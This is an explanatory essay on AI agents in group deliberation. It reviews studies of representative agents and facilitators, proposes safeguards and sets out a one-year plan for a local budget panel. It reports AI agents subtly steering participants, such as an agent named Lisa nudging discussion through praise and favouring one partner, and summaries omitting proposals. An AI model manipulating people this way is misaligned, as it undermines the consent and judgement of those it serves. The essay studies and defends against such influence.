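Participants didn't notice the influence of Lisa, the AI agent, in the private rooms because it came as praise. When one participant suggested inviting an expert to hold a Japanese tea ceremony for schoolchildren, Lisa connected the ceremony with trade routes and resources. The pair had agreed on cultural experiences, but after the private consultations their discussion turned to trade. Participants also selectively brought back points that supported their own side.

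Johnson and colleagues gave one person in each pair stronger preferences, and the AI agent, Lisa, tended to support that person. At the table, the favoured person often noticed this and accommodated the partner. One worried that the partner would feel crowded out "because it was me and this AI thing". The shift worker, who isn't in the room, might not get the same consideration.

Every meeting in the study included Lisa, so it cannot show how far the agent moved the decisions. Participants' ratings of its influence, on a scale from 0 to 100, did not differ reliably between the three arrangements, but with 18 pairs the study could easily have missed a real difference. Still, the findings from the private rooms are a concern for any panel that relies on consent. So are those from the charity groups, which liked facilitators that seem to have steered them.

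### A result close to your wish may owe nothing to you

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) measures how much agents that represent people influence a group's decision. Researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind had language models play 368 invented people, or personas. In each deliberation, five agents each interviewed one persona and then represented it in a discussion of a topic such as deepfakes or privacy. The agents had to divide a budget among four priorities. Each agent sent one message per round, and after every round another model, the Policy Writer, drafted a budget. Its last draft was the group's decision.

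Anthis and colleagues measured how close this decision came to the budget that the persona had wanted beforehand:

$$\text{similarity}=100-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{4}|p_i-g_i|$$

Here p is the persona's percentage for a priority and g is the group's. Suppose a persona wants 40/30/20/10 and the group chooses 25/25/25/25. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80. The formula halves the sum because every percentage point taken from one priority goes to another and would otherwise count twice.

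A persona can score 80 even though its agent had no influence, if the group would have chosen equal shares anyway. If the group would have chosen 35/30/20/15 without the agent, the score would have been 95, so the agent did harm. An agent can also have real influence when the score is low. A persona that wants everything spent on one priority scores only 40 if the group gives that priority 40%, even if its agent raised the share from 25%.

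This problem was large in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which agents in 1,000 deliberations wrote rules for governing groups of AI agents. Personas found the rule they most wanted in 90% of their own groups' policies, but also in 69% of the policies from groups they had not joined. About nine in ten policies required human approval for some kind of action, so a persona that wanted this rule would probably have got it without an agent.

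Comparing a persona's own group with other groups gives a better estimate of influence. Anthis and colleagues did this for 6,000 budget deliberations in which every representative ran on one of Google's Gemini models. The average similarity was 74.99 for the persona's own group and 68.77 for other groups on the same topic. Taking part therefore added about 6.2 points, and most of the score depended little on the persona's agent.

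The same figures can be used to check roughly whether agents had equal influence. On average, a persona's wish was 31.2 points away from other groups' budgets and 25.0 points away from its own group's budget, so having an agent closed about 20% of the gap. Each of five agents would close roughly that much if the Policy Writer averaged their wishes, but the average could also be 20% if some agents had far more influence than others.

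### What gave some agents more influence

Anthis and colleagues looked for such differences in their main experiment, which had 5,947 deliberations and representatives running on five models from different companies. They randomly varied six things, including the instructions that personas gave their agents. Because of this random assignment, a difference in average similarity between, say, wordy and terse agents shows an effect, even though a single agent's score can't.

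Agents had more influence if they spoke later in the round, or if their personas told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or state exact percentages. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less. It made no detectable difference whether an agent used everyday emotional appeals or built arguments step by step.

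The Gemini deliberations showed the same pattern for the instructions and the speaking order. The table gives these effects. The first two are the reported effects multiplied by the full range of the instruction.

| Difference between agents | Gain in similarity, in points |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 |
| Least cooperative instead of most cooperative | 3.1 |
| Stating the persona's exact percentages instead of none | 2.5 |
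| Asking for exaggerated percentages instead of none | 2.1 |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least influential | 1.3 |
| More analytical style | No detectable gain |

These effects are small on a 100-point scale but large next to the 6.2 points that an agent gained by taking part. If the effect of message length is constant across the range, agents with the shortest messages closed about 14% of the gap to their personas' wishes, and those with the longest closed about 25%. Every persona had one agent and every agent one message per round, so a panel that checked only the rules would have judged the process equal.

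It is harder to say whether the extra influence is undue. A longer message may contain more reasons, and Anthis and colleagues accept that someone with detailed, firm views could reasonably want a wordier agent. The finding on analytical style doesn't settle this, because an analytical message isn't necessarily a better one. For example, one plain sentence about an unlit junction can give a better reason than a five-step argument.

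Agents in this experiment had to influence only one reader, the Policy Writer, which ran on the same model every time and wrote every final budget. It may give more space to whoever fills more of the transcript, whereas nine tired residents might skip a 100-word message. Its instructions also required real changes in each new draft, usually moving at least one priority by ten points or more. That could help explain why late speakers did well, since their messages were the most recent when it revised the draft.

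More reassuringly, exaggeration did not help. Some personas told their agents to wait for the first draft and then ask for far more than they wanted, for example 100% when they wanted 60% and the draft offered 40%. This worked no better than stating honest percentages, and in the main experiment it worked worse. A resident who wants her agent to be effective has no reason here to make it lie, although she has a reason to make it long-winded and stubborn. If every resident makes her agent long-winded and stubborn, the advantage should mostly cancel out, and the panel will have more to read and less willingness to compromise.

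### How people felt about being represented

Anthis and colleagues also had 746 Americans go through three processes in random order. In one, they joined a discussion with four AI agents and the Policy Writer. In another, an agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the remaining process, the Policy Writer interviewed them and then wrote the budget alone.

Most people preferred to take part themselves. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average satisfaction was 7.6 for taking part, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that being represented closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between giving views to a single AI and taking part. That figure matches the questionnaire that followed each process, but the same calculation gives about 58% for the final side-by-side ratings and 40% for ratings during the process, so the size of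 the remaining gap depends on when people were asked. People rated being represented and taking part as about equally fair.

But "taking part" meant talking to machines. The study did not include a discussion among humans, and when participants compared that option with having an agent, their opinions split evenly. The budget panel's choice is closer to this comparison.

Participants also preferred assertive representatives. The less cooperative their agent was, the more they liked being represented relative to taking part themselves, and one person complained that their agent "was steamrolled". Companies that sell representative agents would therefore have reason to make them pushy, because pushy agents please their users and win more. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such agents to influence the process.

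### Reliance, skill and knowing one's own mind

Using an agent for a year can make a group less able to work without it. Suppose an AI facilitator writes every summary for a panel of residents. The residents could have written their own in an evening in January, but by December they may be out of practice, and losing the facilitator would disrupt them more than never having had it. Comparing the panel with and without its facilitator would then show a larger difference than in January, even if the facilitator worked exactly as before. To separate influence from dependence, researchers would also need a similar panel that had never used an agent.

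In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, written for the research institute DemocracyNext, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue that deliberation builds abilities that weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. They distinguish AI that replaces an ability from AI that strengthens it. They say an agent that represents someone in a simulated deliberation replaces self-reflection, while a program that asks her to put her values into words before a meeting strengthens it. Habermolt's agents do some of both, because they can interview users about a topic before speaking for them.

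The comparison with muscles is plausible, but Chwalisz and colleagues present the link between people's abilities and better decisions as a hypothesis, and they leave it to future work to measure the effect of different designs. The loss also depends on what the agent replaces. The shift worker can't attend most meetings, so she loses little practice by using an agent, and its questions may make her think about the crossing more than she otherwise would. A resident who is free on Thursday evenings and sends an agent anyway loses more practice.

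Anthis and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this. People changed their own preferred budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part and 13.9 when an agent represented them. The difference is statistically reliable but small, and a larger change is not necessarily a better one. The participants could also follow their agent's discussion as it happened. People who can't, such as those at work during the meeting, might reconsider much less.

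According to LSE's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the political scientists Chris Anderson and Elena Pro argue in Perspectives on Politics that the deeper problem is people losing the capacity to know whether a political opinion is their own. The paradox is that AI can make it easier to take part in politics while making people's judgement less independent. *LSE uuring*, a report by the Estonian broadcaster ERR, gives the article's example of a citizen who writes to a politician with AI's help. The letter combines her thoughts with patterns from the model's training, and even she may not know which parts are hers. Anderson and Pro offer a framework and a research agenda, but do not measure how often this happens.

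Experiments on writing assistants have measured a small part of this influence. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about contested issues, some of them with an assistant that suggested biased ways to complete their sentences. In a survey afterwards, the attitudes of people who had used the assistant had moved towards the position its suggestions favoured, and most of them were unaware of the bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said of an earlier, similar experiment that writing with an assistant "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" because people feel they are expressing their own thoughts (*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, AIhub, 2023).

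This is good evidence that people can miss an influence on their opinions during one writing task. It doesn't show that they gradually lose the ability to recognise their own views; showing that would take repeated measurements over months. But even the short-term effect is a problem for representative agents, because the shift worker is supposed to judge whether her agent's opinion matches hers. If she formed her opinion by approving the agent's drafts, her approval is weaker evidence that it represents her. If she wrote down her views in her own words before seeing any draft, she could compare the drafts with them.

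### Confident people already have too much influence

One could fairly object that this holds agents to a standard no human group meets. On the budget panel, a retired lawyer who attends every meeting and enjoys arguing may already have more influence than three shift workers combined. An agent that conveys an absent resident's views makes that panel more equal. Anthis and colleagues' format also removes some of the lawyer's advantages, since everyone sends one message per round under an alias.

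The objection is right that an agent should be judged against a panel that is already unequal. But agents can also add to that inequality. Lisa tended to support whoever had the stronger preferences, and a facilitator with the same habit would tend to support the lawyer.

There is also a difference of scale. The lawyer sits on one panel, while a single model could serve hundreds. Suppose a city has 100 panels, and on each of them a dominant person shifts the budget for roads by about 5 percentage points, in one direction or the other. If σ is the typical shift on one panel, n the number of panels and ρ the correlation between their shifts, the typical shift in the city's average is

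$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}}$$

If the dominant people's views are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the city's average moves by only 0.5 points, because most of their effects cancel out. A model that shifts every panel by 1 point in the same direction moves the average by 1 point. The model has a fifth of the lawyer's effect on any one panel but twice the dominant people's combined effect on the city, so a resident who watched only her own panel would worry about the lawyer instead of the model.

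But if dominant people tend to be older, richer and more likely to own a car, they may push groups all over the city towards roads. A correlation of just 0.04 between their effects would raise their combined effect to 1.1 points, slightly more than the model's. The argument from scale therefore depends on how much more alike the models' effects are than the people's, and no experiment described here has measured both across many groups.

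AI models can influence a group even when no agent takes part, because many people already consult the same few systems outside meetings. XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers* cites research from the London School of Economics in which 20.3% of Britons used chatbots to look for political information. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he uses chatbots for one to two hours a day to structure his thinking, though his ministry replied to a freedom of information request that he does not use them as minister. If the retired lawyer prepares for meetings with a chatbot, the panel could remove all its agents and still hear a model's arguments from him.

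## Rules and designs that keep an agent's influence in check

Without agents, the budget panel's three shift workers would go back to missing most decisions. Keeping the agents requires three kinds of safeguards. Disclosure means members know which participants are agents and whom they speak for. Contestability means members can challenge and undo what an agent did. Human control of the agenda means people decide which questions and options the group considers, in what order and in what words. These safeguards depend on one another. A resident can't properly challenge a summary if she doesn't know that software wrote it, and her challenge achieves little if the same software decides whether the panel discusses it.

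### What a label should tell people

Residents would learn much more from the label "AI agent for a resident of Mill Lane, last instructed on 4 May, same model as the other two agents" than from "Assistant". They would know that the agent is not an extra neighbour, that the opinion it gives may be out of date, and that agreement among the three agents may reflect one tendency of one model.

Labelling an agent's messages offers little protection on its own, because labelled messages can be just as persuasive as unlabelled ones. Labels can also disadvantage absent people who rely on an agent to speak for them. Players in the description game were less willing to adopt wording they thought an AI had written, so the residents might discount the shift worker's report about the unlit junction because her agent delivered it. The agent could reduce this problem by quoting her own words and marking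 them as hers.

The panel can also change how it reports agreement. "Five members support the crossing" sounds stronger than "two residents and three agents on one model support the crossing", although both may describe the same meeting. The second wording takes no extra work and is less likely to give a false impression of independent support.

No labelling rule will stop an outsider who lies. To guard against one builder sending forty messages to its comments page, the panel could ask commenters for a street address. But some residents would then stay silent because they don't want their neighbours to know what they think.

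### Records, time and a right to object

If the facilitator's summary again leaves out the builder's offer to repair the club's roof at half price, a resident who wants to challenge the summary needs a record of what people said and time to object before the panel spends the money.

Private votes before and after the discussion give the panel part of that record. Each resident writes down her preferred split of the money before reading anything from an agent, and does so again at the end. The difference shows how far she moved, but not whether an agent or a neighbour moved her. Keeping the votes private also avoids the pressure to conform that an early show of hands could create. However, people may defend a number more stubbornly once they have written it down.

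For agents, the equivalent is a log that records each change of position, its date, and the reason or instruction behind it. The Belief Engine produces this log automatically. With an ordinary language model, somebody should test any important entry by rerunning the agent without the stated reason.

Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, argues that organisers should let participants correct AI-written summaries before decision-makers see them, and should offer redress to anyone a summary misrepresents. He imagines a city that receives 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of them about the plan's effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary tool might group those 200 under a general heading such as "community impact" or omit them. Weinberg wants independent tests of whether such tools preserve minority views as well as human summarisers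 do, and says tools that fail should be barred from public use. He also notes that there is no established international standard for AI in democratic deliberation.

These are proposals. A right to make corrections may not be enough by itself, since few of Habermolt's users ever revised an opinion despite its weekly review email. The panel would do better to assign someone to check. A different resident could compare the summary with the recording each month.

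To succeed, a challenge also has to come before the builders arrive. The panel could hold any payment above £5,000 for a week after the summary goes out, though it would sometimes lose a good price because a builder won't wait.

Mandates that expire help keep the shift worker's agent from acting on outdated instructions. If each instruction has a 5% chance per month of going out of date, 14% of them will no longer reflect what she wants after three months, and 46% won't after a year. Renewing them every three months would catch most of these changes early. But if she forgets to renew, her agent should report that it has no current instruction and abstain, so she would lose her vote when she is busiest.

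### Reflection before the discussion

An AI can also help people work out their own views before a discussion starts. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*. The 1,173 American participants discussed one of three policies by text in groups of three. For seven minutes beforehand, some talked to an AI "reflector", some answered written questions alone, and the rest watched an unrelated video. The reflector's instructions were to stay neutral, write two or three sentences at a time, and help people consider what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason.

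| | AI reflector | Written questions | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their rating before the discussion | 30% | 23% | 17% |
| Average change from start to finish, on a 7-point scale | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Narrowing during discussion of the gap between a group's most distant members | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.37 |

People who used the reflector changed their views earlier than the others did, but by about as much in total and in the same direction on average. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the reflector did not systematically steer its users. That seems fair for this reflector and these three policies, but a company could give its own version less neutral instructions.

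The convergence is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues show that each of the three gaps narrowed by more than chance would explain, but they don't show that the gaps narrowed by different amounts. Everyone in a group had also talked to the same model, so they may have converged partly because it led them to think about the issue in similar terms.

The discussions seemed to improve. On a standard index of justification, respect and effort to find agreement, 62% of the reflector groups scored above the median video group. The gain was mostly in groups whose members disagreed. The same model ran the reflector and scored the transcripts, which is a reason for some suspicion, but checks with another model and with human raters supported the scores.

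The panel could benefit from seven minutes of reflection before a divisive item. Residents should record their first private vote before they talk to the reflector, or its influence will become part of the baseline. The video-call experiments with the agent Lisa showed that people easily overlook influence in a private conversation.

### An agent that disagrees on purpose

A right to object does little for people who are afraid to use it. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a devil's advocate, which argues against the majority so that a dissenter is not alone. The study put 48 Koreans into 12 chat groups, each with one "junior" and three "seniors" who could apparently decide part of the junior's pay. Each group made two workplace decisions, one with the agent and one without. The agent posted a counterargument after about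 every eight messages.

On a seven-point scale, the juniors' average satisfaction with the process rose from 3.9 to 4.7, and with the decision from 4.1 to 5.0. Seniors were more satisfied too. But the juniors' sense that it was safe to speak rose only from 3.7 to 4.1, which could be chance with just 12 juniors. The seniors still felt much safer. One junior said, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". A senior found the agent useful at first but "tended to ignore it" over time.

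Each discussion lasted only 20 minutes, and the groups' higher satisfaction doesn't mean they made better choices. Residents who met such an agent every month might also stop listening to it after a few months. The panel could use the agent only when private votes reveal a minority that hasn't spoken in the meeting. Even then, it would add another AI voice, and its counterarguments could steer the group as much as any other agent's.

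### Keeping the agenda in human hands

The most developed example of human control is Stanford's platform for online deliberative polls, which lets its software write very little. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes how it works. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025, usually in video rooms of 8 to 15.

People vet the questions and arguments in advance. During the discussion, the software manages the queue of speakers, limits turns to 45 seconds by default and prompts anyone who has been silent for about three minutes. It writes no summaries for participants and takes no position. Any participant can call a private vote on moving to the next item. The vote passes if at least two people agree and they make up more than half of those who respond. If the group is still talking at 120% of the planned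 time, the software moves on.

Gelauff and colleagues require a human in the loop for most AI interventions in live discussions. When the software detects possibly abusive speech, for example, it polls the participants who were not involved and passes the result to a human supervisor, who decides what to do. The speaking prompts are an exception and go out automatically. Some include the argument that the group has discussed least, which gives the AI a small influence on the agenda. However, it can choose only from a list of arguments that people have approved. The software also skips some prompts at random so researchers can measure their effect.

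Gelauff and colleagues cite a randomised trial in Finland that compared the platform with human moderators, both in person and by video. Opinions shifted similarly in all three. This is encouraging for the platform as a whole, but we can't tell from it which safeguards matter. The design also gives power to whoever vets the agenda. On the budget panel, that should be the residents rather than a council officer.

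Approving a draft gives residents less control than writing one, because they can judge only what the draft includes. They could instead submit questions and options before the facilitator writes anything. The facilitator would merge duplicates and attach the full list to the summary, and nobody could remove items. A proposal left out of one month's summary would then still be on the list the next month.

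Rotating who writes the summaries would reduce a different harm, a model's tendency to skew them in the same direction each time. In the earlier example, the residents undo a quarter of the gap at each meeting, and the youth club's share settles 4 points too low. If residents wrote two of every three summaries and their own biases cancelled out, the average gap would settle at about 1.3 points. In practice their biases won't cancel out fully, and each summary takes somebody an evening to write. Alternating between two agents that run on the same model would help very little.

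A limit on the share of agents is the crudest safeguard. With a limit of a quarter, the nine-member panel could admit only two agents, so one of the three shift workers would lose hers. The experiments on tipping points do not justify a precise limit anyway, because the threshold varied so much between populations. Limits on message length and speed have better support. They removed the AI persuaders' lead over coached debaters, and wordier representative agents won more for the people they represented. A limit of about 60 words per message would treat the three shift workers equally and let all of them keep their agents.

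Occasional meetings without agents would give the panel a comparison, but one panel can learn only so much from them. Suppose the youth club's share varies by about 6 points from meeting to meeting for ordinary reasons. With nine ordinary meetings and three without agents, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$6\sqrt{\frac{1}{9}+\frac{1}{3}}=4\ \text{points}$$

The panel could therefore be fairly confident of an effect only if it were larger than about 8 points. If 100 similar panels pooled their results, they could detect an effect of about 0.8 points. The comparison may still underestimate the agents' influence, because a meeting without agents starts from decisions and summaries that agents helped shape.

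### What the EU AI Act covers

If the panel were in Dublin, it would come under the European Union's AI Act. The Act applies in stages, and an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed some of them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Subject | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
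| Article 5 | Ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50 | Machine-readable marks, for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Annex III | High-risk duties, including for systems meant to influence votes | 2 December 2027, postponed from 2 August 2026 |

Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort a decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. An agent that falsely reports a majority for the crossing is deceptive, but getting a crossing instead of a youth club would be hard to call significant harm. The ban would be even harder to apply to a facilitator that shifts a budget by five points while trying to help. The amendment added two more bans to Article 5, which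 apply from 2 December 2026 according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), but they concern sexual imagery.

Article 50 comes closest to the panel's needs. It requires providers to design interactive systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply it. According to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), the guidelines say an agent has to disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for, and that a generic reference to an "assistant" is not enough. The guidelines are not binding, but breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

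Summaries come under separate rules. William Fry reports that providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated summaries. A visible label is required only for text that informs the public on matters of public interest, and such text is exempt if a person has reviewed its substance and someone publicly identifiable takes editorial responsibility. If the Dublin panel's published minutes count as such text, the resident who checks them against the recording could also help the panel qualify for this exemption, as long as she does more than skim them.

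The Act's strongest duties apply to providers of high-risk systems, including duties to make logging and human oversight possible. Under Annex III, high-risk systems include those meant to influence elections or referendums, or how people vote in them. A neighbourhood budget panel's vote probably doesn't count as either, and a company committee's vote certainly doesn't. Annex III also covers employment, so an agent that helps a committee decide whom to promote may be high-risk, but one that helps it choose a supplier generally isn't.

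Members of a company committee can still expect an agent that talks to them to disclose that it is an AI, but their private minutes need no visible label. The Act also doesn't limit how many agents may sit on a committee, require them to reveal that they share a model, or give members a right to set the questions. A committee that wants those protections has to write them into its own rules.

### What governments use AI for now

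Public bodies mostly use AI for simpler tasks than representing residents. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), developed with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, reviews 50 uses in 22 countries and sorts them into nine types. The most common are analysing large numbers of written comments, answering participants' questions and translating. In Cambridge, England, an AI tool roughly halved the time needed to analyse written responses to a 2024 consultation, according to Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Artificial intelligence can strengthen citizen participation* (2026).

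Most governments in the review adopt AI case by case or through pilots, and the OECD treats AI agents as an emerging possibility. The danger public bodies already face is therefore that a summary leaves out somebody's concern. The OECD recommends that governments disclose their use of AI, involve citizens in overseeing it and keep low-tech alternatives for people with limited digital access. On the panel, this could be a note that a neighbour reads aloud.

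The cases came from desk research, and *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the second chapter of the OECD's review, cautions that its findings do not generalise to all such uses. The cases can show what governments have tried, but measuring how much a tool influenced a decision requires controlled comparisons.

### A one-year plan for the budget panel

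In January, each absent resident writes down what she wants from the year, in her own words and before she sees any draft from her agent. She also lists what the agent may vote on. These instructions expire at the end of March, June and September unless she renews them. The panel then picks three meetings by lot, one in each third of the year, to hold without agents. Neighbours read out the absent residents' notes at those meetings.

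Each month follows the same order:

1. A week before the meeting, residents send in questions and options. The facilitator merges duplicates and attaches the full list.
2. Residents privately write down how they would divide the money before they read anything else from an agent. Absent residents can do this by phone.
3. During the discussion, agents carry full labels and keep each message under 60 words.
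4. Residents write down their preferred split again, and the panel then decides openly.
5. A resident drafts the summary, except in every third month, when the facilitator does. Another resident checks it against the recording, and large payments wait a week for objections.

| What to record | Result that should prompt a change | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Private splits before and after | Residents move towards the agents' proposals at five meetings in a row | Hold the next discussion before the agents contribute |
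| Each agent's position, compared with January | It moved without a new reason or instruction | The agent abstains on that item until its principal replies |
| Every proposal, and whether the summary includes it | The same drafter omits proposals twice in three months | That drafter stops writing summaries |
| The agents' share of all the words | More than a third | Lower the word limit |
| Corrections to summaries | None for three months | Plant a harmless error in a draft and see whether anyone finds it |

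These thresholds are starting points, and the panel should expect some false alarms. Suppose that, without any steering, residents are as likely to move away from the agents' proposals as towards them. Over nine meetings with agents, there is a 46% chance that residents will move towards the proposals three times in a row at least once, but only a 9% chance of five in a row. Requiring five in a row avoids most false alarms but cannot detect real steering until the agents have attended five meetings. Residents may also be moving towards the agents because the agents are right, so an alarm is a reason to run a test before anyone gives up an agent.

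In June and December, the panel compares the agents' positions and its own spending with what everyone wrote in January. If the provider replaces the underlying model, each agent keeps to the positions its principal has confirmed until she has looked at what changed. In December, the six residents who attend and the three who are usually absent also decide whether to keep the agents for another year, and the agents do not vote on that.

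These measures take most residents perhaps ten minutes a month, and about an hour for whoever drafts or checks the summary. If that is too much, the panel can drop the word counts and the planted errors first. It should keep the private votes before each discussion longest, because without them nobody will be able to work out in December what the residents wanted before the agents spoke.
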